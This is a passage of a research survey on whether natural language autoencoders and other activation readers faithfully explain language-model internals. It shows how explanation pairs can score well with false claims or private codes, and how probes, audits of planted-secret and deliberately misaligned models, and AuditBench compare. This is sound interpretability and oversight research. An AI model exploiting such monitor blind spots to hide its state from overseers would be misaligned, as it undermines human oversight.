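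The most direct safeguard is to test readers on cases where trusting the system would be a mistake. After a user reads the explanation of the calculator, an evaluator could ask her whether she should rely on it for her next sum. If she says yes, the explanation has failed, even if she found it clear.

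## Whether decoding is the inverse of encoding

Researchers use "encoding" and "decoding" for several different operations, and whether the two are inverses depends on which operations one compares. In a natural language autoencoder, one model turns an activation into words and a second model can rebuild the activation from them. This seems to guarantee that nothing is lost or added, which would be true if the two operations were inverses.

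### Four mappings and two kinds of inverse

| Mapping | What carries it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input to activation | The target model | The sentence about Mara's flight produces the activation at "for" |
| Activation to input | A search program | The activation leads back to the sentence |
| Activation to text | A verbalizer | The activation leads to "travel plans, a clock time comes next" |
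| Text to activation | A reconstructor | That description leads to a vector close to the activation |

In neuroscience, encoding goes from a stimulus to brain activity, and decoding goes from the activity back to the stimulus. In an autoencoder, the encoder compresses the input. The verbalizer is therefore the NLA's encoder, although a neuroscientist would say it decodes the activation.

The target model and the reconstructor both turn text into activations, but reading a description of a state doesn't put the target model in that state. As Šekrst and Geld note, the state produced by reading and the state described lie in different regions of activation space, which is why the reconstructor needs its learned formula.

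"Inverse" also has more than one meaning. Let $f$ be a mapping from a set $X$ to a set $Y$, and $g$ a mapping from $Y$ back to $X$. Then $g$ is a left inverse of $f$ if $g(f(x))=x$ for every $x$ in $X$, a right inverse if $f(g(y))=y$ for every $y$ in $Y$, and a two-sided inverse if both conditions hold.

Suppose a cloakroom gives every coat its own ticket and has some tickets left over. Looking up the coat for a ticket is a left inverse of handing out tickets, because each coat's ticket leads back to that coat. It isn't a right inverse, because the leftover tickets have no coats. A function $f$ from $X$ to $Y$ has a left inverse exactly when it is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, and it has a right inverse exactly when every element of $Y$ is an output of $f$.

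A language model accepts a finite number of prompts, but there are infinitely many vectors, so almost no vector is the activation of a prompt. At best, a program can recover the prompt from an activation that some prompt produced. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly states that transformers aren't invertible in the strict, two-sided sense, but are if one considers only real inputs. If a researcher alters an activation by steering, almost certainly no prompt produces the resulting vector.

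### Distinct prompts have distinct states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a language model's weights start at random values and training uses ordinary gradient descent, then with probability 1 any two different prompts have different activations at their last token. The map from prompts to these activations therefore has a left inverse. Researchers had often assumed that it doesn't, because several of the model's components can give the same output for different inputs.

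The proof starts with two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the distance between their last-token activations $r$ as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$D(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, much as a curve on paper has no area. It can't be zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts, for example by making an attention head copy the first token at which they differ. Random weights therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set without volume.

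The researchers also looked for collisions in real models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, no two had the same last-token activation. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, and again found no collisions among over 343 billion pairs per model.

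Their program SIPIT uses this result to recover prompts. The activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the program can try candidates for the first token until one produces the observed activation, keep that token, and move on to the next. Recovering Mara's 13 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000 would take at most about 1.7 million attempts. The program usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. It recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

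SIPIT needs the activations at all positions of a layer, whereas a standard NLA uses the activation at only one. That single activation also determines the whole prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats the difficulty as computational, since injectivity already ensures that only one prompt matches the hidden states.

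The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits per entry it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The vocabulary has 128,000 tokens (about $2^{17}$), so there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than possible activations, and some prompts must share an activation. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and ordinary texts may never collide. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no exact collisions in Llama 3 or Qwen models, even after rounding activations to 8 bits, but the hardest pairs became less well separated with longer contexts and coarser rounding.

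Recovering the prompt from a state does not explain the state. An auditor usually has the prompt already, and recovering "Mara's flight leaves at six" doesn't show whether the model represented the flight as a morning or an evening one, because the recovered sentence would be the same in both cases. The theorem also holds before training, when the weights are still random, so an untrained network's states determine the prompt just as well, even though the network has learned nothing about flights or mornings.

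Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe's failure can't be due to missing information. This is true in the narrow sense that every detail of the prompt makes some difference to the activation, but the difference may be tiny, and later layers may not use it.

### Reading a state and writing to it

Mapping activations back to prompts concerns whole inputs, but people who interpret networks more often want to read one property from a state or change that property. Reading a property and changing it can require different directions, even in a very simple system.

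Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors that measure brain activity. One records a signal $s$ plus noise $n$, such as a heartbeat. The other records only the noise:

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

The best decoder subtracts the second sensor's reading from the first, because $x_1-x_2=s$. Its weights are (1, −1), so the second sensor gets as large a weight as the first even though it carries no signal. The encoding pattern, which is how much each sensor changes when the signal rises by one, is (1, 0). A surgeon who used the decoder's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

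Haufe and colleagues also show how to calculate the pattern $a$ from the decoder's weights $w$:

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ contains the variances and covariances of the sensors. If $s$ and $n$ are independent, with variances 1 and 4, then

$$\Sigma_x w=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

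and the decoder's output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). One can safely read a decoder's weights as a pattern when the sensors are uncorrelated, which is hardly ever the case in brain recordings.

The difference matters when someone tries to change the signal. Suppose $s$ is 2 and $n$ is 5, so the sensors read 7 and 5. One way to raise the signal to 3 is to add the pattern, which gives 8 and 5. Another is to move along the decoder's weights by adding (0.5, −0.5), which gives 7.5 and 4.5. The decoder returns 3 both times, but the second change also lowers the heartbeat from 5 to 4.5. The decoder reduces two numbers to one, so it has many right inverses, and only one of them changes the signal without changing the heartbeat.

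In neuroscience, encoding models predict brain activity from a stimulus or task, and decoding models predict the stimulus or task from brain activity. A good decoder shows that the activity contains the relevant information, which is enough for a device that lets a paralysed person communicate. But Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) warn that decoding models cannot in general serve as models of how the brain processes information.

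### Prediction and control in language models

Researchers who steer language models often reuse a probe's direction, as if reading and writing were the same. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each kind, and $I$ is the identity matrix. For two sensors with a noise variance of 4 and a difference of (1, 0), the formula gives a direction proportional to (4 + λ, −4). This direction approaches that of the decoder (1, −1) as λ approaches zero, and that of the pattern (1, 0) as λ becomes very large.

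They compared steering directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, so no direction could score better just by disrupting the model more. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, at ten layers each. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best direction for probing was.

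Reading with probes and writing with steering directions also transferred differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted one linear map from model A's activations to model B's, and another from B's to A's. The two maps are not inverses. Transferring a steering direction from A to B uses the first map, but applying A's probe to B uses the second, because B's activations must be converted into A's format before the probe can read them. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance.

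The gap between reading and writing depends on the property. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it, and found almost 0° for answer format and about 83° for hallucination. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a readable direction for whether a gambler's earlier results were final or only on paper. Adding that direction left the median wager unchanged, and steering in opposite directions didn't produce opposite effects on risk-taking.

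Probes can still help with control. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies conflicting instructions. Steering along the direction that best separated the cases raised the main score only from 0.132 to 0.156, while steering along the average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, raised it to 0.530. In Othello-GPT, the directions that a linear probe found also worked well for editing the model's representation of the board.

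Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, call the gap the "predict/control discrepancy", a term from Wattenberg and Viégas. For several methods that read activations, they tried to build the reverse map, from the method's output back to an activation. For the logit lens, they used a pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute for matrices with no true inverse, to convert edited token scores back into an activation. The pseudo-inverse of the decoder (1, −1) is (0.5, −0.5), the vector that also changed the heartbeat.

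They used these reverse mappings to make models write about ten simple topics, such as coffee and snow. Success varied between topics and models, and editing the models' internals often made the text less coherent. The logit lens and a related method did better than sparse autoencoders and probes, but asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than any of them.

For explanations in words, reading an activation and writing one therefore need separate tests. A verbalizer could correctly report a morning flight by using parts of the activation that only cancel out something else. A reconstructor could turn the word "morning" into a vector that changes the model's answer, even if the original activation contained nothing about the time of day.

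### A perfect round trip with false words

Training an NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor together may not correct false explanations. If the FVE reached 1, the reconstructor would be a left inverse of the verbalizer, recovering every activation from its explanation, but the explanations could still be false.

Suppose a verbalizer always names the right animal, but someone swaps "cat" and "dog" in every text it writes and swaps them back before the text reaches the reconstructor. The reconstructor receives the same words as before, so the score doesn't change. But a person who reads the text before the words are swapped back sees "dog" wherever the activation represents a cat, and every claim about these animals is false.

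Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved the general version. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor, and $\sigma$ any rule that replaces each text with another without ever merging two texts. Relabelling the verbalizer's output and undoing this before reconstruction gives

$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V,$$

where $R\circ V$ means applying $V$ and then $R$. Any score that depends only on the whole round trip is therefore the same for every relabelling.

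Another of Denamganaï's propositions is that how well a reader, whether a person or a program, can pick out the true account of an activation depends on whether they give the words the same meanings as the verbalizer does. If the relabelling is random, the explanation helps the reader no more than a text about something else would. No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that readers will learn the truth. Denamganaï adds that the proof does not settle whether higher scores tend to go with truer explanations among the NLAs that training actually produces.

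Converting a text to an activation and back also fails to recover the original, for a simpler reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations barely changes the reconstructed activation, so many texts produce almost the same vector, and the original wording can't be recovered from it. At best, a verbalizer can return a sentence with the same meaning, so the two models aren't two-sided inverses.

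An imperfect score leaves even more room for false claims. Suppose the target model has four equally likely states: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and the squared distance from each state to the average is 9 + 1 = 10. If the explanation includes only the first number, the reconstructor minimizes its expected squared error by outputting 0 for the second. The squared error is then 1, and the FVE is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

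| What the explanation states about the second number | Best FVE | True claims about the second number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | No claims |
| A random guess | 0.9 | 50% |
| The correct value | 1 | 100% |
| Always the wrong sign | 1 | 0% |

If the text's guesses about the second number are random, the reconstructor learns to ignore them. If they always have the wrong sign, it learns to reverse the sign. The score depends on how much each number varies, not how much it matters. If the large number represented the topic of a conversation and the small one represented whether the model suspected a test, an explanation could score 0.9 without any information about the suspicion.

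### False starts, flipped claims and private codes

These constructions show what could happen, and an experiment that Denamganaï cites shows something close to it in a trained NLA. For the warm start, the researchers asked Claude for false statements related to each text instead of the usual summaries. For example, given an advertisement about Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

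After the warm start, the NLA trained on false summaries had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary NLA. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 0.68 and 0.70, almost closing the gap. But when Claude Opus 4.8 checked the final explanations against the texts, it judged only 0.7% of the claims from the NLA trained on false summaries to be true, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. The ordinary NLA's figure was 21% before reinforcement learning.

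One possible reason is that the false summaries usually still quoted the last words of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of the summaries about those last words reached an FVE of 0.67, so a small amount of true information may account for most of the reconstruction, like the first number in the example. The falsehoods may also have followed patterns that the reconstructor learned to use. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. It also used a small model, and even the ordinary NLA made far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6.

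The same researchers found that training does remove some kinds of false text. They gave every summary an extra sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence vanished from the explanations within 100 steps. A constant sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor, whereas a false statement can help if it varies with the activation.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims in the explanations produced by a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Each test replaced one specific claim with a false alternative, reran the reconstructor, and measured how much the score fell. If a claim matters to the reconstruction, the score should fall by more than a threshold, but it did so for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The explanations as a whole still scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is a mismatched activation and 1 is a perfect match.

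Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the test is insensitive. A similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But paraphrasing the explanations changed the score little, while masking their content words lowered it sharply, which suggests that the score depends on the gist of a text rather than its details.

Dingeto concludes that most of the details are missing from the activation itself. By the injectivity theorem, no detail of the prompt can vanish completely, but a detail that shifts the activation very slightly is missing for practical purposes, because a reconstructor that leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained cannot detect it.

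To test whether a pair can invent its own meanings, Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, some false wording became important to the reconstruction. In one case, the wording described a fact the target model hadn't encountered yet, so it couldn't have described anything in the activation.

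A separate reconstructor, trained without the pair's texts, exposed these private codes. Between 53% and 89% of the claims that carried a code mattered to the score with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% did with the separate one, while true claims remained important. Denamganaï tried a similar exchange between two released NLAs and found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma but not in the one for Qwen. Such codes can arise, but they don't seem to be the main problem in released NLAs.

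Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model with small additional predictors that keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial scenes, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. In a small pretrained language model, probes could read the facts reliably, but a new NLA stated them correctly less than half the time.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

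Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying a state and characterizing it. Suppose an explanation claims that a state is active on apologetic words such as "sorry", and that in this state the model is choosing to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state by specifying which region of activation space the reconstructor should target. The second characterizes the state by attributing a particular role to it.

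If the identifying part of the explanation is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the claim about bad news does not lower the score. Replacing that claim with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt vector. A false claim therefore scores nearly as well as a true one if it produces nearly the same vector.

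They make the same point with the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas from these phrases would give them the same score.

This reading makes it less reassuring that, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found earlier, deleting true claims usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims about a text are also, on average, the ones that identify its activation most precisely.

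### Replies and a decisive test

Defenders of NLAs can answer that no verbalizer starts training with an arbitrary vocabulary. The warm start teaches it ordinary English, and a penalty keeps it close to that style. Swapping "cat" and "dog" would increase this penalty without improving reconstruction.

This is a good reason to expect familiar words to keep their usual meanings, but it makes those meanings depend on the summaries. The NLA with the false start shows what can happen when the summaries are wrong. Claude can read a text and summarise it accurately, but it is guessing when it writes what the target model must be "thinking about". The warm start can therefore teach a verbalizer what "suspects a test" means without teaching it when the claim is true.

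Another reply is that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, but these tests would not detect a consistent change of meaning. If the verbalizer wrote "dog" for every cat, the French version would have "chien", and a reconstructor that had learned the swap could still recover the cat. An independent reconstructor is a better check because it would interpret "dog" as meaning a dog.

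The best reply comes from steering with edited explanations, because this tests the explanations against the behaviour of the target model, which is not part of the pair. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" made the model end its couplet differently about half the time. If the pair had swapped the meanings of these words, the same edit would have pushed the model towards "rabbit", and the researchers would have noticed.

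Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits have real effects, but they say the evidence comes from the steering experiment rather than the reconstruction score. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" led the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and only the model's output could show what that region does. A successful edit shows that the reconstructor can write "mouse" into the state, but the verbalizer could still have been wrong to read "rabbit" there.

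Šekrst and Geld propose testing claims about a state's role by editing them one at a time. If the rebuilt vector hardly changes, the score doesn't support the edited claim, and researchers should treat the claim as unverified. If the vector does change, they can steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

To test the claim "the flight is in the morning", researchers could change "morning" to "evening", steer at the word "for", and ask the model which meal Mara should eat before she leaves. This question is better than a sentence completion because the answer needn't contain either edited word. They should also try replacing "in the morning" with "at six", which could mean morning or evening. If the model had assumed a morning flight, steering with this edit should make "breakfast" less likely. If it has no effect, the original state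 may not have contained that assumption, even if the edit to "evening" works. Edits to unrelated details, scaled to the same size, would show how much any disturbance changes the answer.

A convincing study would fix hundreds of such predictions in advance, use an independent reconstructor, and cover NLAs with a wide range of FVE scores. If the predictions succeeded more often for NLAs with a higher FVE, good reconstruction would be useful evidence that an explanation is true, though not a guarantee. Bazzani and Mossing found that some useful content disappears while reconstruction keeps improving, which suggests that any relationship between the two won't be simple.

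## Whether the explanations reveal more than the model's input and output

An explanation of an activation can be true but useless to someone who has read the conversation. For example, an activation reader might report that Mara's text is about travel, which is already clear from the text. A report that the model has assumed a morning flight would add information, but only if the claim comes from the model's state. Most activation readers are themselves capable language models, so the reader could instead have guessed this from words it recovered from the activation.

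Several groups have compared activation readers directly with careful reading of the transcript, and the activation readers have mostly done badly. People who trust these methods point to audits in which the methods exposed something hidden, but critics argue that a careful reader of the transcript could have found most of it too.

### What an activation can add to a text

A model computes its activations from its input and its weights. Denamganaï uses this fact to work out where privileged information could come from. Let $Y$ be whether some claim is true, $T$ the text up to a certain token, $h$ the activation at that token and $Z$ the explanation of it. If the text settles the claim, as Mara's sentence settles whether she set an alarm, then

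$$I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;h)\le I(Y;T),$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. For claims of this kind, no explanation can contain more than the text does.

An activation can add information about the weights to what the input and output show, and so about what this particular model has learned and how it processes the text. Someone who knew the weights could calculate every activation by running the model, but an auditor with only a transcript can't. Methods that read activations could therefore have an advantage on claims about what the model assumes, plans or would have done under other circumstances.

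The inequality limits how much information an explanation can contain, but it doesn't limit how easy that information is to use. An explanation can help a reader without containing anything new, because it may make obvious a fact that is hard to extract from the text.

### Answers from the text alone

Li and colleagues started with questions that earlier studies had used to show that activation readers work. The questions are about facts related to something in the target model's input, such as a country's currency. A LatentQA decoder that read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of them correctly, averaged over six kinds of fact. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the input text and the question had the same average. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did better than the decoder, 68% to 61%. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a decoder reveals more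 than a model could infer from the input text.

The decoder never saw the text, so it might have used something else in the activations. To test whether the text was recoverable, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct it from the activations. An ordinary Llama given these imperfect reconstructions again averaged 64%. The decoder could therefore have relied on text recovered from the activations, although the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

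A better test needs facts that only the target model was trained on. Li and colleagues made up people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained target models on their biographies. When the attributes matched what one might guess from a person's name, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, it was right 3% of the time. Its answers about the shuffled people matched their original attributes better than their new ones, so it had probably been inferring countries from names.

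They also varied which model had learned the facts, which were about people with invented names and attributes. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes.

| Who had learned the facts | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target model | 0% | 0% |
| Both the target model and the reader | 24% | 35% |
| Only the reader | 27% | 37% |

The last row is the most damaging because the target model had no information about these people, yet both readers did as well as when it had all of it. The readers' answers apparently came from what they had learned themselves.

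The zeros in the first row are less conclusive. Those questions had more possible answers, which made lucky guesses rarer. The target model could answer questions about the invented people, but the facts may have been hard to read from the activations the researchers used. Even in the middle case, a linear probe averaged only 25%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that decoders fill gaps with their own knowledge than that they can't read what the activations contain. It also used models with about eight billion weights and decoders that predate the 2026 improvements.

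### Predicting the effect of an edit

Auditors often want to know why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activation readers help answer that question for behaviour that nobody had planted.

The program CHIVE runs a target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for surprising behaviour in the responses, edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the original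 names had caused most of the mistakes.

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. A second AI agent reads the transcript and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The test includes only edits whose measured effect was either at least 50 points or at most 15. Some agents can also consult one tool up to five times: an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The score, AUROC, is the probability that an agent rates a random effective edit above a random ineffective one, so guessing scores 0.5.

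| Agent | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The table covers 1,294 edits for Gemma. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B. Neither allowing more queries nor having another Claude model search overnight for better prompts and settings made a difference.

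The tools did influence the agents' answers. The NLA changed Opus's answer for 16% of effective edits and 10% of ineffective ones, usually towards "no effect". As a result, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones.

In one case where the NLA helped, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the explanations suggested that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't. The agent correctly inferred that the edit would have no effect.

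In another case, the NLA misled the agent. When a user asked about streamers' goals, Gemma filled in the Twitch channel "xqc" because that name was the default value in an unrelated tool. The explanations at that point mentioned listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't change which channel Gemma filled in.

The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but a reader could already see both in the transcript. The explanations explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 effective edits. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones, but adding these clues to the prediction based on the transcript alone raised its score by 0.001.

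This is the most realistic of the tests, but it favours the transcript because the causes were mostly simple features of the prompt, which a strong language model can often spot by reading. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

### Mathematics without written steps

Activation readers should be most likely to reveal more than the input and output when a model reasons without writing anything down. A July 2026 test required language models to answer about 900 competition math problems immediately. An NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer, and another language model graded the description. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B on the 123 easiest problems.

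| The explanation... | Gemma's answer was right (45 problems) | Gemma's answer was wrong (78 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| mentioned Gemma's answer | 84% | 47% |
| singled it out from other numbers | 42% | 0% |
| hinted at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% |
| contained something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

Llama 3.3 70B gave similar results, and the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B did much worse.

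The explanations may describe reasoning when it takes place, and Gemma may often have been guessing when it got a problem wrong. But a verbalizer that recovered the problem and the answer from the activation and made up the steps between them would produce the same pattern, because it is easier to invent steps that lead to a right answer than to a wrong one.

Two checks make the second account hard to dismiss. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fake explanations from the problem statements alone. The best of ten fakes let the reconstructor rebuild the activation as well as the real explanation did, though a single fake usually did worse. In the second, the researchers gave an activation oracle the activations from the problem text. The oracle could write convincing solutions that ended in the right answer, but it seemed to do so just as often when the target model had got the problem badly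 wrong. In those cases, the solutions are very unlikely to have described the target model's own reasoning.

The NLAs may also be too imprecise for this task. The researchers varied only the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys. For all three NLAs, using the average activation across these versions gave a better reconstruction than the NLA did. Gemma's NLA still captured some of the differences between versions, so more accurate NLAs might recover more of the reasoning.

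### The true account among false ones

Denamganaï tested how well explanations help a reader tell true claims from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and then changed one or two claims in each to produce up to eight false versions. For Mara's sentence, the true account might be "The user is setting an alarm before a flight", and a false version might replace "flight" with "train". A judge, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the NLA explanation and picked the account that the explanation supported.

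A judge can sometimes spot the original just from how the accounts are worded. Denamganaï therefore repeated every test with an explanation from a different conversation. If $A$ is the share of rivals that the true account beats, and $A_0$ is the same share with the wrong explanation, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

With explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, $A$ was 0.615 and $A_0$ was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052/0.437, or about 12%. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain was 26% with the NLA and 19% with an activation oracle. The logit lens gave a gain of at most 7%. When the same judge read the transcript, the gain was nearly 100%.

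The explanations did much better when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. With Qwen's explanations, the correct account ranked above 86% of these alternatives. An explanation can therefore preserve the gist of a conversation while losing or garbling the details that would rule out a close falsehood. But the transcript is enough to determine whether each claim in these comparisons is true, so this test could not have revealed privileged information even if the explanations contained some.

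In a companion experiment, the judge had to decide whether a hint had caused Qwen's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours D. If its answer changed from B to D, the hint had caused the new answer. Denamganaï matched each such case with one in which the same hint pointed to B, the answer Qwen also gave without the hint. In both transcripts, a hint names a letter and Qwen picks that letter.

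The hints that changed Qwen's answer always pointed to wrong options, while the others usually pointed to right ones, so a judge that knew the right answers could often guess whether a hint had changed the answer without knowing anything about Qwen. On sets of questions where every hint pointed to a wrong option, no method that used the activation or its explanation gained more than 8%. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

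Yet the same activations did contain the information. A linear probe on them separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.72 on another for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. On the questions from the first set that Qwen got wrong without a hint, where knowing the right answer doesn't help, the probe scored 0.84, but with so few questions the true value could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.96.

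### Why a probe can find what the text leaves out

A probe has to capture only one distinction, so it can use a direction that accounts for a tiny part of the activation. Training a verbalizer for reconstruction only weakly rewards mentioning such a direction, because a hint's influence probably shifts the activation much less than the question's topic does.

The warm start may add to the problem, because the Claude model that writes the summaries is given the hint but not the answer the target model would have produced without it.

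The probe may be detecting something correlated with the hint's influence, such as the model's uncertainty about its answer, and the model may not use that information. Still, the probe's success suggests that activations just before the answer contain at least some information about what the model would have done without the hint, although Bazzani and Mossing suspected that there is little. The two studies used different hints and read different tokens, so both could be right about their own cases.

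The explanations came from a single token, and an explanation from another token might have mentioned the hint. Denamganaï also asked the activation oracle only to "Describe this text", at a layer it hadn't been trained on. An oracle that could answer direct questions about the hint might have done better.

### An author's native language

Bazzani and Mossing report the clearest case in which explanations were more useful than the text. They chose three attributes that a model might infer to predict the next word but that its training probably doesn't teach it to report: the native language of someone writing in English, the period in which a book was written, and the age of a blogger. They removed texts that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B then guessed each attribute from either the text or NLA explanations of four to eight of its own activations on that text. Qwen was more accurate with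 the explanations for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

Qwen's activations evidently contained information that Qwen couldn't report when prompted. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on native language and historical period from the text alone, so this information isn't privileged in the strict sense. The explanations made it easier to use without adding any, which the inequality allows. An auditor of a model of Qwen's size could just use Opus, but there may be no stronger model to use for the most capable models, so explanations of this kind would be more valuable for them.

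Part of the advantage may come from the procedure. Qwen received eight explanations of each activation, or 32 to 64 per text, and it might also do better when given the text itself if it first wrote dozens of descriptions of it. The verbalizer had also learned from Claude's summaries what is worth mentioning about a text. A useful control would train another copy of Qwen on the same summaries but let it read the text instead of the activations. If its descriptions helped just as much, the gain would come from learning to describe texts well.

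### Secrets, hypotheses and causes

The best evidence for privileged information comes from models with planted secrets, such as the Taboo models and the deliberately misaligned Claude model. In both cases, activation readers helped uncover information that was in the weights but not in the text.

Explanations may not be the best way to uncover hidden behaviour. Denamganaï cites AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, on which tools that only question the model beat tools that read its activations. Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to read from activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on one narrow secret leaves a concept active that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. Most natural behaviour is caused by something in the prompt, as with the names "max" and "min", so nothing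 seems out of place. This difference would explain why the same tools succeeded in the audits and failed in CHIVE.

Defenders often answer that activation readers are meant to suggest hypotheses, as they did for the Russian replies. To test how much these hypotheses add, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues described four behaviours from the original NLA study to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which were trained before that study came out. Without seeing activations, each model listed five possible causes for each behaviour. For every behaviour and both models, the cause that the original researchers had found with the NLA was among the first three in at least six of ten attempts. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 listed that cause first in nine of ten attempts and Opus 4.5 in three.

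People who already knew the causes wrote these descriptions, and their wording may have made the causes easier to guess. An auditor also has to notice a behaviour before asking about it, and explanations can help by drawing attention to transcripts that look harmless. But once auditors have a specific behaviour to explain, they can easily list possible causes, and the hard part is finding the right one.

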